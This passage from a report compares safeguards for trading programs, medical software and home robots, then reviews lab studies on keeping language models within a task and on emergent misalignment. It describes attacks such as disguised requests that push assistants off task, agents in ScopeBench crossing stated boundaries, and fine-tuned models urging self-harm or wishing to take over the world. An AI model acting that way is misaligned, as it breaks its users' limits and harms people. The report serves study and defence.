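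The kill function, in Article 12, lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its orders that have not yet gone through. The firm must be able to tell which program, trader or client sent each order, so that it can stop one faulty program without stopping everything else. The kill function can't reverse completed trades. Suppose a program buys shares and is due to sell matching futures a moment later, so that the firm loses nothing if the price falls. If the program is halted between the two trades, the firm is left holding the shares with no protection. Article 14 therefore requires firms to plan for managing their outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut a program down without creating disorderly trading.

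How much of this applies depends on how autonomous the program is. According to the European Commission, the testing requirements exclude only programs that choose investments but leave people to place the orders by hand.

The law firm Macfarlanes notes in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* that the regulation doesn't mention AI. In February, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published a briefing for national supervisors, whose practice had diverged on matters such as pre-trade controls and testing (ESMA, 2026). The briefing is not binding, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their programs in the annual self-assessment. A year may be too long between assessments. The regulation requires firms to record who made and who approved each material change to the software, which assumes that a person makes each change. But a model that keeps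 learning from market data can change its behaviour without anyone editing the code.

### AI in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. The danger is usually slower than in trading, because a poor credit model may lose money or turn away good borrowers for years. In April 2026, US regulators replaced their main guidance on such models, a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which two other banking agencies issued jointly, applies mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

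It sensibly advises that a bank extending a model beyond its original purpose should consider further analysis of the new use and review its existing controls, because even a sound and accurate model can be risky if misused. Validation normally comes before first use. If an urgent need makes a bank start earlier, it can limit the model's use or watch it more closely, which amounts to a small first stage.

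The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce answers) because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a model that scores loan applications but not an agent that moves a customer's money.

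In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework for the AI that the April guidance left out. OCC (2026) calls this technology "Super Intelligence", although the term includes ordinary generative models. The framework lists 16 components, beginning with a defined purpose and permitted use. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), the components also include restricted permissions, human approval for consequential decisions, and procedures for suspending a system or reversing its harmful actions. The framework is for bank examiners and creates no new requirements.

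American bank supervisors are mostly still asking questions about AI. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report from June that relies on unnamed sources, says that examiners were asking about kill switches but were gathering information rather than restricting particular uses. By October, they also wanted to know how banks stop agents from exceeding their authority, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has asked the public how its examiners can distinguish controlled experiments from unsafe adoption, which suggests that it has no agreed stage gates for AI.

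Britain has gone further towards supervised trials. Under the AI Live Testing scheme, selected firms test AI applications with help from the regulator and Advai, a company that tests AI systems. FCA (2026) lists eight firms in the second group, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, with projects that include payments made by AI agents and checks for money laundering. The trials involve real customers in a controlled live market, according to Retail Banker International (2026). The second group began in April 2026 and was due to finish by the end of the year, with an evaluation to follow in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, the scheme shows that supervised live trials are possible but provides little evidence on whether they catch faults. The FCA announcement does not mention a pass mark.

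In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice but proposes no new rules. The faults the regulator found were mostly in management. Some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was accountable for them, so there was no clear route for escalating risks when they emerged, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that others failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. It adds that the regulator plans a framework for agents covering their identity, the authority people delegate to them, and who is accountable for what they do.

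### Medical software

Errors in medical software harm patients one at a time, and often nobody can tell. If a program misses a small tumour on a scan, the patient goes home reassured. A year later a doctor finds a larger tumour, which looks like bad luck. The harm may take minutes or years to appear, and whether anyone can undo it depends on how soon somebody notices.

Errors in medical software may show up only when someone counts them. Many American hospitals used a program sold by the records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) compared its alerts with what happened to patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that, at the alert setting they studied, the program missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. A doctor who saw one missed case could not have inferred that figure, because sepsis is hard to spot anyway.

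Medical device law begins with intended use, the maker's statement of what a product is for and for whom. The same software can be a wellness product or a medical device depending on that statement. US regulators authorized IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, only for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease.

In the United States, a manufacturer may not market a medical device for a purpose that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not authorised, but a physician may generally use it for that purpose. Unless the software itself checks the patient's age or diagnosis, only the label marks the limits of its intended use.

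The FDA sorts medical devices into three risk classes, which determine how much scrutiny a device gets before launch. Most class I devices need no review before sale. For class II, which includes most AI software, the maker usually shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. For class III, the riskiest devices, the maker has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly, normally with clinical evidence. The equivalence route permits a kind of scope creep. Device B may closely resemble device A, and device C may resemble B, but C may differ a good deal from A without anyone having compared the two.

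The EU classifies medical software by the worst harm that could result from relying on it. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa at least. It is in class IIb if the decision it informs could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if that decision could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product. Limiting software to a narrow task doesn't by itself lower its class, so a program with a single function is in class III if a mistake in that function could cause death.

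The rules for medical software also depend on its autonomy. Under a US law of 2016, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device, provided that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly does not qualify for this exemption. The exemption relies on the professional as a safeguard, which is reasonable if the professional has time to review the recommendations.

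Device law long assumed that a product stays the same after approval. AI developers want to retrain their models on new data, but reviewing every update would be slow. It would be reckless to approve updates in advance without conditions, so in 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise planned changes through a predetermined change control plan. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new submission.

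A hypothetical program looks for bleeding in head scans and has learned from two makes of scanner. Its developer wants to add a third. The protocol might require a test on 1,000 scans the program has never seen, including 300 from the new machine. The developer could release the update only if the program caught at least 92% of bleeds on every make of scanner; otherwise hospitals would keep the old version. The assessment would deal with the risk that learning the new scanner makes the program worse on the old ones.

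This is a stage gate in the strict sense, but a narrow one. The updated device has to stay within its intended use, so the developer couldn't use the plan to start detecting brain tumours. Passing a test on 300 scans is also weak evidence of how well the device detects rare kinds of bleeding, since those scans might include only two or three examples.

After launch, American medical device makers must generally report deaths and serious injuries within 30 days of learning of them, and European makers must report most serious incidents within 15 days. Thirty days would be far too long for a trading fault. In medicine, the larger problem is that these deadlines start only when somebody suspects the device, so EU law also requires makers to collect data on how their products perform in use.

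The EU's AI Act will add duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. These duties were due to apply from August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to August 2, 2028. The new date is December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including software that assesses a person's creditworthiness. The Act also has its own version of the FDA's plan. A change that the provider specified at the first assessment is not a substantial modification, so it needs no new assessment. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the device law, including its treatment of AI, so the duties could change again before they apply.

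### Home robots

A home robot moves among people who have had no training and may not have agreed to have it there. A toddler may grab its arm or a dog may bite it. The home has stairs, cables and spilled water, and the owner rearranges the furniture. An injury takes about a second and can't be undone. The robot's cameras also record bedrooms and visitors, and leaked images can't be taken back.

A home robot can't be fenced off from people as a factory robot can, because it has to touch things, and sometimes people, to be useful. ISO 13482, an international standard from 2014, covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, machines that physically assist a person's movements, and machines that carry people. As in other safety engineering, the maker works through a list of hazards and warns users about any remaining risk. The list includes incorrect decisions by the robot as well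 as collisions, batteries and instability. ISO's revision widens the scope to service robots in general, including those in shops and other public places.

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. The main European law is the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It comes close to a legal definition of confinement by requiring that the control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". These machines must also be able to record data about safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct the machines at any time. If machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting a person in the robot's path, an outside body must assess it.

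The regulation excludes household appliances that the EU's electrical or radio equipment laws already cover, so it generally does not apply to robot vacuum cleaners. In the United States, the maker of an ordinary consumer product needs no federal approval before selling it, but must report a defect that could create a substantial hazard, normally within 24 hours of learning of it.

These rules were not written with products like NEO in mind. NEO is a humanoid robot from the company 1X, about 1.68 metres tall and weighing about 30 kilograms. 1X opened orders in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and promised the first American deliveries for 2026. The robot is meant to tidy, fetch things and fold laundry, and to learn more chores after purchase. For a chore it hasn't learned, the owner can book a 1X employee to operate it remotely, looking through its cameras. 1X says that the owner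 must approve each session, can put rooms off limits, and can have the software blur people in the picture. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO in 2025, a remote operator controlled everything she saw it do.

Handing control to a remote operator is a sensible form of escalation, because a person can recognise a hot pan that the software has not encountered before. Recordings of these sessions can also be used to train the robot. But each session lets a stranger see inside the home and handle things there. None of the rules described here sets training requirements for operators or limits how many robots one person may supervise.

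The larger gap is that the rules assume a defined task. If a robot will learn chores its designers haven't chosen yet, the maker would have to assess "housework", which includes tasks as different as carrying laundry downstairs and handing a glass to a child. The Machinery Regulation's outside assessment may not help, because it depends on whether machine learning performs a safety function. A robot could use learned software for every chore and still avoid the assessment if a conventional circuit stops the motors.

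### A vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds

Rules for right conduct are much easier to write for a machine with one job. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner sucks up spiders and beetles. In *LADYBIRD*, Bendel (2017) uses a decision tree to describe a design for one that avoids killing harmless insects.

In a decision tree for a robot vacuum cleaner, the robot checks whether something is in its path, whether it is an animal and, if so, how big it is. A cat is too big for the nozzle to harm, but a ladybird is not, so the robot stops for a ladybird and may alert the owner or try to scare the insect away. Other considerations apply if the object isn't an animal. Numbered notes at the branches give the moral, economic or safety reason for each choice, and the maker could print them in the manual.

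Recognition is the difficult part, as it was for the Andersons' medicine robot. Bendel proposes combining a colour sensor, a program that detects the pattern of dots, and software that identifies the whole animal, because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots.

He accepts that not everyone shares the morals built into the robot. Some people use a vacuum cleaner to get rid of spiders, and they could buy a different version or have theirs modified. He argues from this that a moral machine needs no global ethics, since inside a home the owner can decide what it should do. That is reasonable for ladybirds, but it works less well when the robot can affect someone besides the owner, such as a guest who doesn't want a camera pointed at her.

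LADYBIRD was a design study, and Bendel planned a student project to build a prototype, so the paper is evidence that people can write such rules, but not that a robot can follow them. It also shows how closely the rules depend on the machine's body. The tree lets the robot ignore a cat because a cat doesn't fit in the nozzle. If the same robot had an arm for picking up toys, it could drop something on the cat or pinch its tail. The maker would then have to rewrite that branch, even if people's views on how to treat cats stayed the same.

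### The three domains compared

| | Trading programs | Medical software | Home robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | A fault repeats an order thousands of times | A wrong result leads to missed or mistaken treatment | The robot hits, drops or falls on someone, or its camera exposes private life |
| How fast | Seconds | Minutes to years | About a second |
| Can anyone undo it? | Partly, by cancelling orders and some trades | Sometimes, if somebody notices in time | Rarely |
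| Who is exposed | The firm, other firms and investors | Patients, one at a time | Residents, visitors, children and pets |
| Rules before launch | Tests, preset limits and sign-off within the firm | Outside review for most products above the lowest class, tied to intended use | Mostly the maker's own risk assessment |
| Rules after launch | Real-time monitoring, a kill function and annual review | Incident reports, and updates within an authorised plan | Defect reports and recalls |

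Safeguards that work in one field often fail in another. A dollar limit protects a broker because most of what can go wrong can be measured in money. The nearest equivalent for a home robot is a limit on force and speed. This reduces injuries from collisions, but a slow, gentle robot can still hand a toddler a bottle of bleach. In medical software, a maximum dose blocks overdoses but not a normal dose of the wrong drug.

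Human approval works for prescriptions, as in Utah's pilots, because a patient can usually wait for a physician. In trading, a person can't approve each order when a system sends 1,000 a second. With a home robot there is time to ask, but the person nearby may be a child, and a trained remote operator has to see inside the house to judge, which reduces privacy.

Starting small protects people better in finance than in medicine. A trading firm can cap the first day's exposure at $10,000, which keeps both the chance and the size of a loss small. A hospital that begins with 100 patients limits how many can be harmed, but not how severely.

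Stopping an autonomous system works better as a safeguard in some domains than in others, although it is the safeguard people most often assume will work anywhere. It works fairly well for a trading program if someone then manages the open positions, and for software that reads routine scans if a radiologist is free to take over. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so it falls if someone cuts the power. A 30-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 235 joules, roughly as much as a 5-kilogram weight falling from a second-floor window.

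An instant halt could be the most dangerous response for a robot lifting a person out of bed. If the motors lose power, the arms may drop the person. If the brakes lock, the person is left hanging, perhaps with a strap across the chest and nobody else in the house. European machinery law already requires that an emergency stop create no additional risk. To meet that requirement, designers have to choose a safe response for every moment of the lift. The robot should lower the person while the bed is still underneath or continue to the chair once it is closer, and it must keep enough power in reserve to finish either movement.

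## Laboratory experiments on narrowing general models

If a rule limits a system to a defined task, a developer who starts from a general-purpose model has to make the model keep to that task. The easiest way is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. It might tell the model to answer questions about bank accounts and decline everything else. Researchers have also tried stronger methods, such as further training and removing parts of the model. They have mostly measured whether the model stays on topic, and much less often whether it has lost its other abilities.

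### Training a model to refuse

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared six methods on small Mistral, Granite and Llama models. They sorted a public collection of tasks into categories, such as judging whether a film review is positive, summarizing news and working out what a short program does. In each experiment they chose some categories for the model to accept and others for it to reject, usually with 2,048 training examples for each side. They then tested the model on new examples from those categories and on categories it had not seen in training. The unfamiliar categories matter most because no developer can list every irrelevant request users will make.

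- Prompting tells the model which requests to answer. The other five methods also used this prompt.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on worked examples: correct answers to permitted requests, and "I cannot answer that" for the rest.
- Direct preference optimization gives the model a better and a worse reply to each request and trains it to favour the better one.
- A probe is a small separate classifier. It reads the model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a request) and decides whether to block the request.
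- Circuit breakers retrain the model so that its activations for forbidden requests no longer resemble the original ones, while those for permitted requests stay almost the same. The model's reply to a forbidden request then falls apart. Asked for a letter to its younger self, one such model repeated "words TV" over and over.
- The sixth method applies fine-tuning and then circuit breakers.

In one experiment on Mistral, the permitted requests came from six categories of language tasks, and the forbidden training examples were math problems and short programs.

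| Method | Permitted requests wrongly refused | Forbidden requests refused, familiar categories | Forbidden requests refused, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference optimization | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |

Fine-tuning worked very well on familiar categories of request but much less well on new ones. The model had apparently learned to refuse mathematics and programming requests rather than everything outside its job. The probe did much better on new categories but refused almost a fifth of legitimate requests. When Yunis and colleagues swapped the roles and permitted only mathematics and programming, circuit breakers refused 96% of requests from new categories, the probe 93% and fine-tuning 52%.

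The forbidden training examples came from only two categories in the first experiment and six in the second. Fine-tuning worked better in the second, but the model still answered about half of the unfamiliar requests. In other experiments, fine-tuning became much more reliable when the same number of forbidden examples came from more categories. Most methods also worked quite well with as few as 128 examples, so a developer gains more from collecting different kinds of irrelevant request than from collecting more of one kind. Circuit breakers had their largest advantage when the examples came from few categories, but they were hard to tune, and small changes in the length of training could alter the results a great deal. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning or a probe for most developers.

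They then attacked the scoped Mistral models in seven ways. Some attacks put false instructions in the user's message or began with a permitted exchange, and one used a second model to keep rewriting a refused request. No scoping method came close to perfect, and prompting and fine-tuning resisted the attacks poorly. Circuit breakers, alone or after fine-tuning, gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering legitimate requests. The probe resisted attacks well but continued to refuse legitimate requests.

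A comparison of activations before and after training suggests a reason. Fine-tuning and preference optimization mainly changed how the model processed the end of a prompt, whereas circuit breakers changed how it processed the whole prompt. Attackers may therefore have fewer ways around circuit breakers, though the comparison covers only one model.

The attack results are also rough. The rewriting attack was resource-intensive, so the researchers ran it on only ten prompts per dataset, and even ten refusals out of ten would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%. They detected refusals mainly by searching for words such as "cannot" near the start of a reply. One attack, which encodes the request, produced mostly garbled replies or generic greetings, yet by this measure it seemed to defeat every method.

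### Larger models and disguised requests

Prompting works much better on some larger models. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and six closed ones. The researchers wrote 21 system prompts, each turning a model into a specialised assistant, for example for a bank or for scheduling medical appointments. The prompts listed allowed and forbidden behaviour and included examples of good refusals.

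The off-topic requests were multiple-choice questions from a standard test of general knowledge. Another model rewrote each question to look like part of the assistant's job without changing what information it asked for. For example, the banking assistant might receive a chemistry question presented as a step in checking a customer's account.

| Model | Legitimate requests accepted | Plain off-topic requests refused | Disguised off-topic requests refused |
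|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed on topic almost all the time without any further training. The largest Qwen model answered most of the disguised off-topic questions, so size alone does not explain the difference. Mistral refused more of them, but it also turned away about a quarter of the people it was supposed to help. These questions were disguised with only one round of rewriting. Lei and colleagues transformed a coding question further and got flagship GPT and Claude models to answer it, although it was outside the assistant's job.

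Lei and colleagues also conclude that models that reason at length before answering are easier to lead off topic, but their results for Qwen are mixed. Switching reasoning on lowered the share of disguised questions that the 32-billion-parameter version refused from 17% to 4%, but raised it from 24% to 93% for the 30-billion-parameter version.

A failure can make the next one more likely. Before any failure, a human-resources assistant built on Llama refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions and 69% of disguised ones. After it had answered one disguised question, it refused only 53% of plain questions and 3% of disguised ones in the same conversation. Tests that start a new conversation for every question would overstate how reliably this assistant stays on topic. The failures also violate the rule of three's assumption of independence.

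Adding an instruction after each user's message to return to the system prompt raised Llama's refusal rate on disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and the model still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. With the same instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, accepted only 57% of legitimate requests, down from 97%. A developer would have to test such a fix on each model, and probably again after each update.

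Activation steering, another option, adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's activations while the model runs. In Lei and colleagues' tests, this raised a small Qwen banking assistant's refusal rate on disguised questions from 24% to 45%. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies the technique to models that take images as well as text, and reports that steering balanced refusing irrelevant requests with answering relevant ones better than the alternatives tested.

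The newest models in OffTopicEval date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. *ScopeBench* (2026) provides more recent evidence, from agents. It ran 30 web tasks in two versions, with and without a stated boundary. Automatic checks found that agents crossed the boundary in 4.4% to 32.2% of runs, depending on the model. A judge that examined the full record found 331 further violations, which raised the estimated range to 13.3% to 65.6%. More capable models were not reliably better at respecting the boundary. This is a pilot with few tasks, and the higher estimates depend on the judge, but the results suggest that an operator who relies on automatic checks will miss many violations.

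These failures also matter more than most of those in OffTopicEval, because an agent that crosses a boundary has already done something its user told it not to do. A banking assistant that answers a chemistry question wastes a little of the bank's money. Lei and colleagues treat that mistake as a sign that the assistant would not keep to its other limits either, but they did not test whether it would, for example, reveal a customer's balance.

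### A mathematical limit on off-topic answers

Attack tests cover only attacks somebody has thought of. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove a limit that holds for every possible prompt.

M(y|x) is the probability that a system M gives answer y to prompt x. The system has an atomic certificate for y if M(y|x) ≤ ε for every x, where ε is a small number. It has a domain certificate if this bound holds with the same ε for every answer in a forbidden set. Nobody can list all forbidden answers, so Emde and colleagues check a finite collection of off-topic ones.

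The VALID method uses a large general model, L, and a small guide model, G. G is trained only on text from the domain and never receives the user's prompt. It estimates how likely an answer is as in-domain text.

1. L reads the prompt and writes a candidate answer of N tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
2. The system finds the probability that L gave this answer, L(y|x), and the probability that the guide gives it, G(y).
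3. It divides L(y|x) by G(y). If the result is no more than 2ᵏᴺ, it sends the answer to the user. The developer chooses k, and a lower k is stricter.
4. Otherwise it discards the answer and L tries again, up to T times in all. If every attempt fails, the system declines the request.

For any prompt, then:

M(y|x) ≤ T × 2ᵏᴺ × G(y)

The system can send y only if L(y|x) is at most 2ᵏᴺ × G(y), so the chance of writing and sending y on one attempt cannot exceed that amount. With T attempts, the chance is at most T times that amount. This limit does not depend on the prompt x, so no wording can raise it. If an attacker makes L almost certain to give a forbidden answer, the ratio in step 3 increases and the system discards the answer. The guide is a guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and it is independent because it ignores the prompt.

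Emde and colleagues illustrate the ratio with a simple case. L gives every token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the answer is in the domain and 0.01 if it is not. Suppose the developer sets k at 2, which allows a ratio of up to 4 per token, and permits one attempt. The in-domain answer has a ratio of 2 per token and passes, while the off-topic answer has a ratio of 10 and fails. If the off-topic answer is ten tokens long, its limit under any prompt is:

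1 × 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰ = 0.04¹⁰ ≈ 1 × 10⁻¹⁴

For the in-domain answer of the same length, the limit is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 × 10⁻⁷. L gives that answer with a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰, so the limit does not block it.

The certificate is weaker than this number suggests because it limits the probability of only one exact answer. Instructions for tax fraud can be worded in many ways, and if a trillion wordings each had a limit of 10⁻¹⁴, their combined probability could still be as high as 1%. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the limits for all forbidden answers is impractical, so their domain certificate uses the single worst answer in a test collection.

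The experiments tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For medicine, L was a Llama model with eight billion parameters, and the guide had 184 million parameters and was trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. With thresholds that rejected 10% of good answers, 95% of the off-topic answers across the three domains had limits below 10⁻¹⁰.

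The medical model lost more correct answers under stricter certificates. It scored 73.4% on a standard benchmark without a certificate, 66.7% with a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵, and 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰. The strictest setting therefore lost about a third of the correct answers.

The certificate also does not cover wrong answers inside the domain. "Take two tablets a day" and "take ten tablets a day" are both plausible medical writing, and the guide may score them almost equally. Emde and colleagues say that such a small model often cannot distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings.

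Another problem is that the guide checks the reply without the prompt. If someone asks a tax assistant how often a tax report is due, "Once a year" is a good answer. The guide may also accept that reply when someone asks how often to shower, although it is terrible advice. Emde and colleagues suggest training the large model to repeat the subject in its reply, since a guide trained only on tax would be likely to reject a sentence about showering.

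### Building a model without the other skills

Every method described so far leaves a general model in place and tries to control its replies. A developer who wants to limit what the model can do needs one that lacks skills outside the intended task. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied how to build such a model, either by training a new one only on that task or by cutting down a general one.

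Training only on the desired task can fail even when there is plenty of data. The researchers showed this with an artificial problem about parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each example had 64 digits, of which only four groups of four mattered, and the network had to learn which digits were in each group. In the easy tasks it output the parity of one group, and in the hard task the parity of all 16 digits.

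The researchers trained 40 networks on the easy and hard tasks together, and 27 of them learned the hard task within two billion examples. Most of those 27 needed no more than 200 million. They also trained 40 networks on the hard task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

The easy tasks probably helped because the networks learned useful intermediate steps from them. A network that can already find the parity of each group only has to combine four results, whereas one trained on the hard task alone has to find the right 16 digits out of 64 with no partial success to guide it. Depth also helped. With one layer of internal neurons instead of two, 19 of 40 networks learned the hard task, and they took much longer.

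The experiment gives some support to Carlsmith's suggestion that a developer might need a broadly trained model even for a specific job like designing railways. But Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the task is contrived, and point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. The experiment shows that narrow data is sometimes not enough, but it does not measure how often that happens in useful work.

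A developer can cut down a general model by pruning it. For each neuron, the developer measures how much the model's average error on the wanted task changes when that neuron is missing. The developer then removes the neurons that matter least and trains the remaining network a little more on that task.

The alternative is distillation, in which a new, smaller network learns to copy all the probabilities the general model outputs, not just its top answer. If the general model rates a handwritten digit as 90% likely to be an 8 and 7% likely to be a 6, the small network learns that the two look alike.

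Michaud and colleagues first compared the methods on recognising handwritten even digits, starting from a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons. Every method had to reach 97% accuracy. Pruning needed fewer training examples for a given network size than either distillation or training from scratch. Only pruning could consistently produce networks with fewer than 25 internal neurons that met the target.

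The researchers then pruned a one-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it further on Python code. Pruning again needed less data than the alternatives to reach a given level of performance. The comparison assumes that a general model already exists, so the pruned network starts with knowledge from training that someone else paid for.

However, a smaller model is not necessarily narrower. After the extra training, Llama models with randomly chosen parts removed predicted Python about as well as those with the parts least relevant to Python removed. This suggests that a model's skill at Python is spread widely through the network, probably along with its other skills. Removing the neurons least relevant to Python may therefore leave much of the model's knowledge of chemistry or history intact.

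In the parity networks too, pruning for one hard task often left the skill for another hard task partly recoverable with a little more training. Training the network on the wanted task before pruning, with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero, prevented this. The unwanted skill then did not recover at any level of pruning.

But Michaud and colleagues did not test what the digit and Llama models could still do outside their tasks. Only the parity networks provide evidence that a developer can remove an unwanted skill, because the experiments on realistic models measured size and efficiency. Someone who wants a medical model that can't explain how to make weapons would need to test for that ability.

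### Narrow training with broad effects

Narrow fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident when they fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Other teams produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. The resulting models sometimes gave answers that encouraged self-harm or expressed a wish to take over the world.

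Any fine-tuning might disturb a model, so a sound experiment needs a control. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trains one set of Qwen models on insecure code or bad medical advice and a matching set on secure code or good advice. If only the models trained on bad examples become harmful in other domains, the content of those examples is the likely cause.

The effect's frequency varies greatly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six models made by fine-tuning two base models on three sets of bad advice. One gave misaligned answers 18% of the time (±8 points), and the other five almost never did. The paper's explanation is that ordinary chat in the training data suppressed the effect.

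*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it brittle. A handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because of the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could make the models misaligned and realign them repeatedly.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by contrast, describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. These findings are compatible if many models are susceptible but how badly each is affected depends on the details of the data.

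Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a simple account of where the harm appears. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code and three kinds of bad advice, in 12 combinations of model and training data. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's activations on the training prompts and on 822 ordinary user prompts that could be answered harmfully. They then measured how far each user prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another model scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were.

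Answers tended to be worse when the prompt was closer to the training data. The average correlation between distance and score was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse ranking. The original models showed almost no such pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how well a model would behave afterward.

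The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts before calculating it, and they report the result from the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest. Their scoring model's scores also correlated only moderately with people's, at 0.60. Still, the pattern held in all 12 combinations and across many layers.

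The form of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. The rate of misaligned answers fell for every model and dataset they tried, by an average of 52.5%.

Li and colleagues dispute other researchers' explanations that the model takes on an evil persona, or that it changes along one internal direction shared by all misaligned models. When they used prompts to make models act out an evil persona, distance from the training data made no difference to the answers. The internal direction depended on the training data. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model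 trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned, so a developer could not rely on one correction for every case.

The cause is still disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that misalignment scores can change substantially when a different judge rates the same answers, and that the scores may not distinguish harmful intent from a general loss of ability. It proposes comparing each model with its original version and a harmless control across eight kinds of misbehaviour.

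If Li and colleagues are right that the harmful effects are worst on questions close to the training data, scoping gives limited protection from this problem. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on its old correspondence with patients, some of which contains bad advice. The worst effects would appear on similar questions, which the scoped model is supposed to answer. Having the model refuse to discuss politics or poetry would hide only the milder effects. The clinic would do better to check its training data and then test the model on related medical questions.

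### Who draws the boundary

All of these tests require someone to decide beforehand which requests belong in the domain. Lei and colleagues asked three people to check each legitimate question and replaced any they disagreed on. The off-topic questions came from general-knowledge exams and had little to do with the assistants' jobs. These choices give clear results but leave out the borderline questions that a developer most needs to think about. For example, a patient renewing a prescription may ask whether she can take the tablet with grapefruit juice, and sensible people might disagree about whether a renewal program should answer.

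The sample for each assistant was also small, at 50 legitimate questions per language. Even if an assistant accepted all 50, its refusal rate on similar questions could still be as high as 6%, the 95% upper confidence limit under the rule of three.

A question can also be on topic and still have no good answer. In *ELOQ*, Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that answer from retrieved documents. They used 2,000 news articles to generate more than 10,000 questions that sound relevant but can't be answered from the articles. A language model listed the claims in an article, the researchers hid some of them, and the model guessed what was missing. Guesses that the article did not support became the basis for questions. One asked how Justin Jefferson's catching ability influenced the Minnesota Vikings' decision to draft him, although the article never discussed that decision.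 A topic filter would let this question through, and the assistant might then invent a reason.

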